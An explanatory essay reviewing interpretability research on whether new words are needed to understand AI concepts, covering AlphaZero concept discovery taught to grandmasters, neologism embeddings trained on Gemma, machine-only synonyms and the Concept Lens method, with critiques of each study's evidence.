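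Hewitt and colleagues assume the first premise, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the activations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. A machine that learns without people can therefore arrive at many of their concepts, though it may have others too. The premise is even less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people.

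A more serious objection is that combinations of existing words may be enough to describe these concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others. Without "house", people would have to repeat its description every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not establish the title's claim that we *can't* understand AI with the words we have. People would also need a definition or examples before a new word could help them understand anything.

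It helps to distinguish between controlling a concept, naming it and understanding it. Someone controls a concept if they can make the model's output show more or less of it. They have named it if they have a word or phrase that identifies it. They understand it if they can recognise it in new cases and predict what the model will do.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search follows the resulting lines of play to find the most promising one.

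The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. An idea that separates the two versions probably emerged late in training and is unlikely to be simple. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose, x₁⁺, x₂⁺, …, with a worse line that it had considered, x₁⁻, x₂⁻, …. They assumed that a concept made the difference and that a direction v represents it. To find v, a program makes the sum of its entries, ignoring signs, as small as possible, subject to

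φ(xₜ⁺) · v ≥ φ(xₜ⁻) · v for every step t.

The concept score must therefore be at least as high in the better line at every step. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries at zero, so that v depends on few activations. As printed, the condition also allows v to be all zeros, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has three activations:

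| Step | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) gives gaps of 1 and 2, and no other direction meets the condition with a smaller sum. The real layers had 16,384 activations, so far too many directions would satisfy only two comparisons. The program therefore added worse lines that branched off at later moves. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, it reversed the inequality.

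Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the better line from the worse one. An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions, then trained on some of them and took a test on the rest. It had to learn more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
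- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions the program used. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates were kept. A direction counts as "novel" if it fits a sample of AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so some player may already have had the idea. There is also little direct evidence that the new directions influence AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues showed that pushing the activations along a concept's direction could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that concept, but they tested this on familiar strategic themes rather than the new directions.

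### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and different players got different ones. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of times each player found AlphaZero's move, without saying which player is which:

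| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle that illustrates one of the concepts they had to learn, White can move a bishop straight to a good square, which is what the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the good square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves for this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

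Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

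The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No other grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles for comparison, so the players may have improved by learning AlphaZero's general style, or just by getting used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues admit that the players may have been primed in this way, though they think it less likely with players of this strength. They did make such a comparison for the computer student, which learned less from random positions. The human results show that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after a short lesson, but not that they learned the particular concepts.

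If the players did learn the concepts, they understood something that nobody had named. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as a mixture of better piece placement and exploiting weaknesses, but warn that this description may be incomplete. Their method teaches with examples, so it doesn't need a shared language, which counts against the view that people need new words before they can learn such concepts.

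### Training one new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, applied the proposal for new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word or piece of a word that it can read as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word, which we can call "blick", and trained only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless "blick" appears in the prompt.

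To teach a concept such as "single-sentence answer", they added "Give me a blick answer" to 700 questions. Each question came with answers y⁺ that showed the concept and the model's ordinary answers y⁻. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]) − log σ(βΔ(y⁺))

Δ(y) is how much training has raised the log probability of the answer y, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. The first term rewards favouring y⁺ over y⁻. The second rewards making y⁺ more likely, because the program could otherwise satisfy the first term by making y⁻ much less likely and y⁺ slightly less likely.

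They then asked the model what the new word meant, although it had never seen a definition, a step called self-verbalisation. They either asked for synonyms or asked twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. Finally, in the plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or instruction and checked whether it had the same effect.

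The table shows how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers each method closed. Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2, so a method that closed 98% of the gap produced answers of about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Instruction from the model's answers | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
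| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words give excellent control over everything except long text. They also worked for five narrower concepts, such as references to islands or payments. For four of the five, the results matched or nearly matched the training answers.

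The evidence for naming is weaker than the 83% suggests, because a description can pass the plug-in evaluation and still name the wrong concept. The researchers trained the "wrong answers" word on answers that were factually false or otherwise flawed. But the instruction derived from the model's description was to produce random words, strings of characters, cut-off replies and refusals. It scored 127% because a judge rating how wrong an answer is will give gibberish high marks.

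### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and cut the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, because the words change a model's behaviour in the intended way but people see no connection between the word and the behaviour. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

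These words are less mysterious than they seem. Gemma's output defined the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". That etymology is invented, but "lack" follows from the definition. Asking for "a text answer" shortened the replies almost as much, to 17.7 sentences, so part of the effect may come from putting almost any noun in that place. A test with random nouns would show how much of the effect is specific to "lack".

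Some synonyms probably describe the word that the new embedding started from more than the concept it was trained to represent. The embedding for "short text" began as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single", which hardly changed the output.

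### Do these experiments need new words?

All seven concepts in the table began as plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible", which the researchers used to produce the training answers. Known words were therefore enough to specify them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with ordinary instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. When Park and colleagues asked the model what the new word for the children's answers meant, it sometimes replied with made-up words such as "poornessily".

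A fairer test of the argument needs a concept that comes from a machine. In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the best and worst of them. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. The word had some effect, but people learn little from this about what makes Gemma rate an answer highly.

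The later paper tried a harder case, answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, which nobody can describe simply. After Hewitt and colleagues had trained new words for "likely", "short" and "containing numbers" together, the word for "likely" succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. But the word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, so Gemma may have learned mainly that short answers tend to be likely. Hewitt and colleagues object that when they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short. But only 24% of those answers were likely, which suggests that the word loses much of its effect when the answers can't be short.

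### Reading concepts that take several words

Many concepts that have no single word can be named with a familiar phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method for finding such phrases in a language model's activations. Earlier "lens" methods rank single words, or pieces of words, by how strongly the activations point to them. For example, if a prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the answer is "event horizon", and a model presumably represents the concept "black hole" before reaching it. An earlier lens shows "black", which could equally be part of "black coffee".

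Concept Lens takes high-ranking pieces such as "black" and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, using the original prompt as context. It then puts each candidate C into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." While the model reads that unrelated sentence, its activations still carry traces of the concept. The method extracts them as a direction:

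v_C = Σₜ αₜ(φₜ(C) − μₜ)

φₜ(C) is the list of activations at word t of the sentence, μₜ is the background level at that word, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. After adjusting for differences between layers, the method ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the original activations.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The expected phrase reached the top ten for 37% or 55% of the prompts on average, depending on which earlier lens supplied the clues. For a method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, the figure was 22%. When the researchers added the expected phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time. Most failures therefore happen because the model doesn't generate the phrase as a candidate.

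They also tested whether the directions affect the output. One prompt might ask for the capital of a country that it describes without naming, New Zealand, while its partner describes South Korea. The researchers ran the first prompt, removed the "New Zealand" direction from its activations and added the "South Korea" direction. A clean swap means that "Seoul" enters the ten most likely answers and "Wellington" drops out. These are the results for the models with the most and the fewest clean swaps, using one of the two earlier lenses:

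| Change to the activations | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the original concept and add the new one | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Only add the new concept | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Only remove the original concept | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The random control makes this good evidence that the directions carry specific concepts and can control the answer, at least in some models. But the researchers chose both concepts in each swap, so the test doesn't show that the method would have found them on its own. They also acknowledge that a model may reach an answer without the intermediate concept a person would expect.

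Concept Lens can reveal differences that don't appear in the model's output. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to a contradictory one. Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the first and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. Existing words were enough to describe this difference, which supports the objection that combinations of known words can describe a lot. But every candidate is a phrase that the model can already write, so if a model used a concept that no phrase fits, Concept Lens could at best return the nearest familiar phrase.
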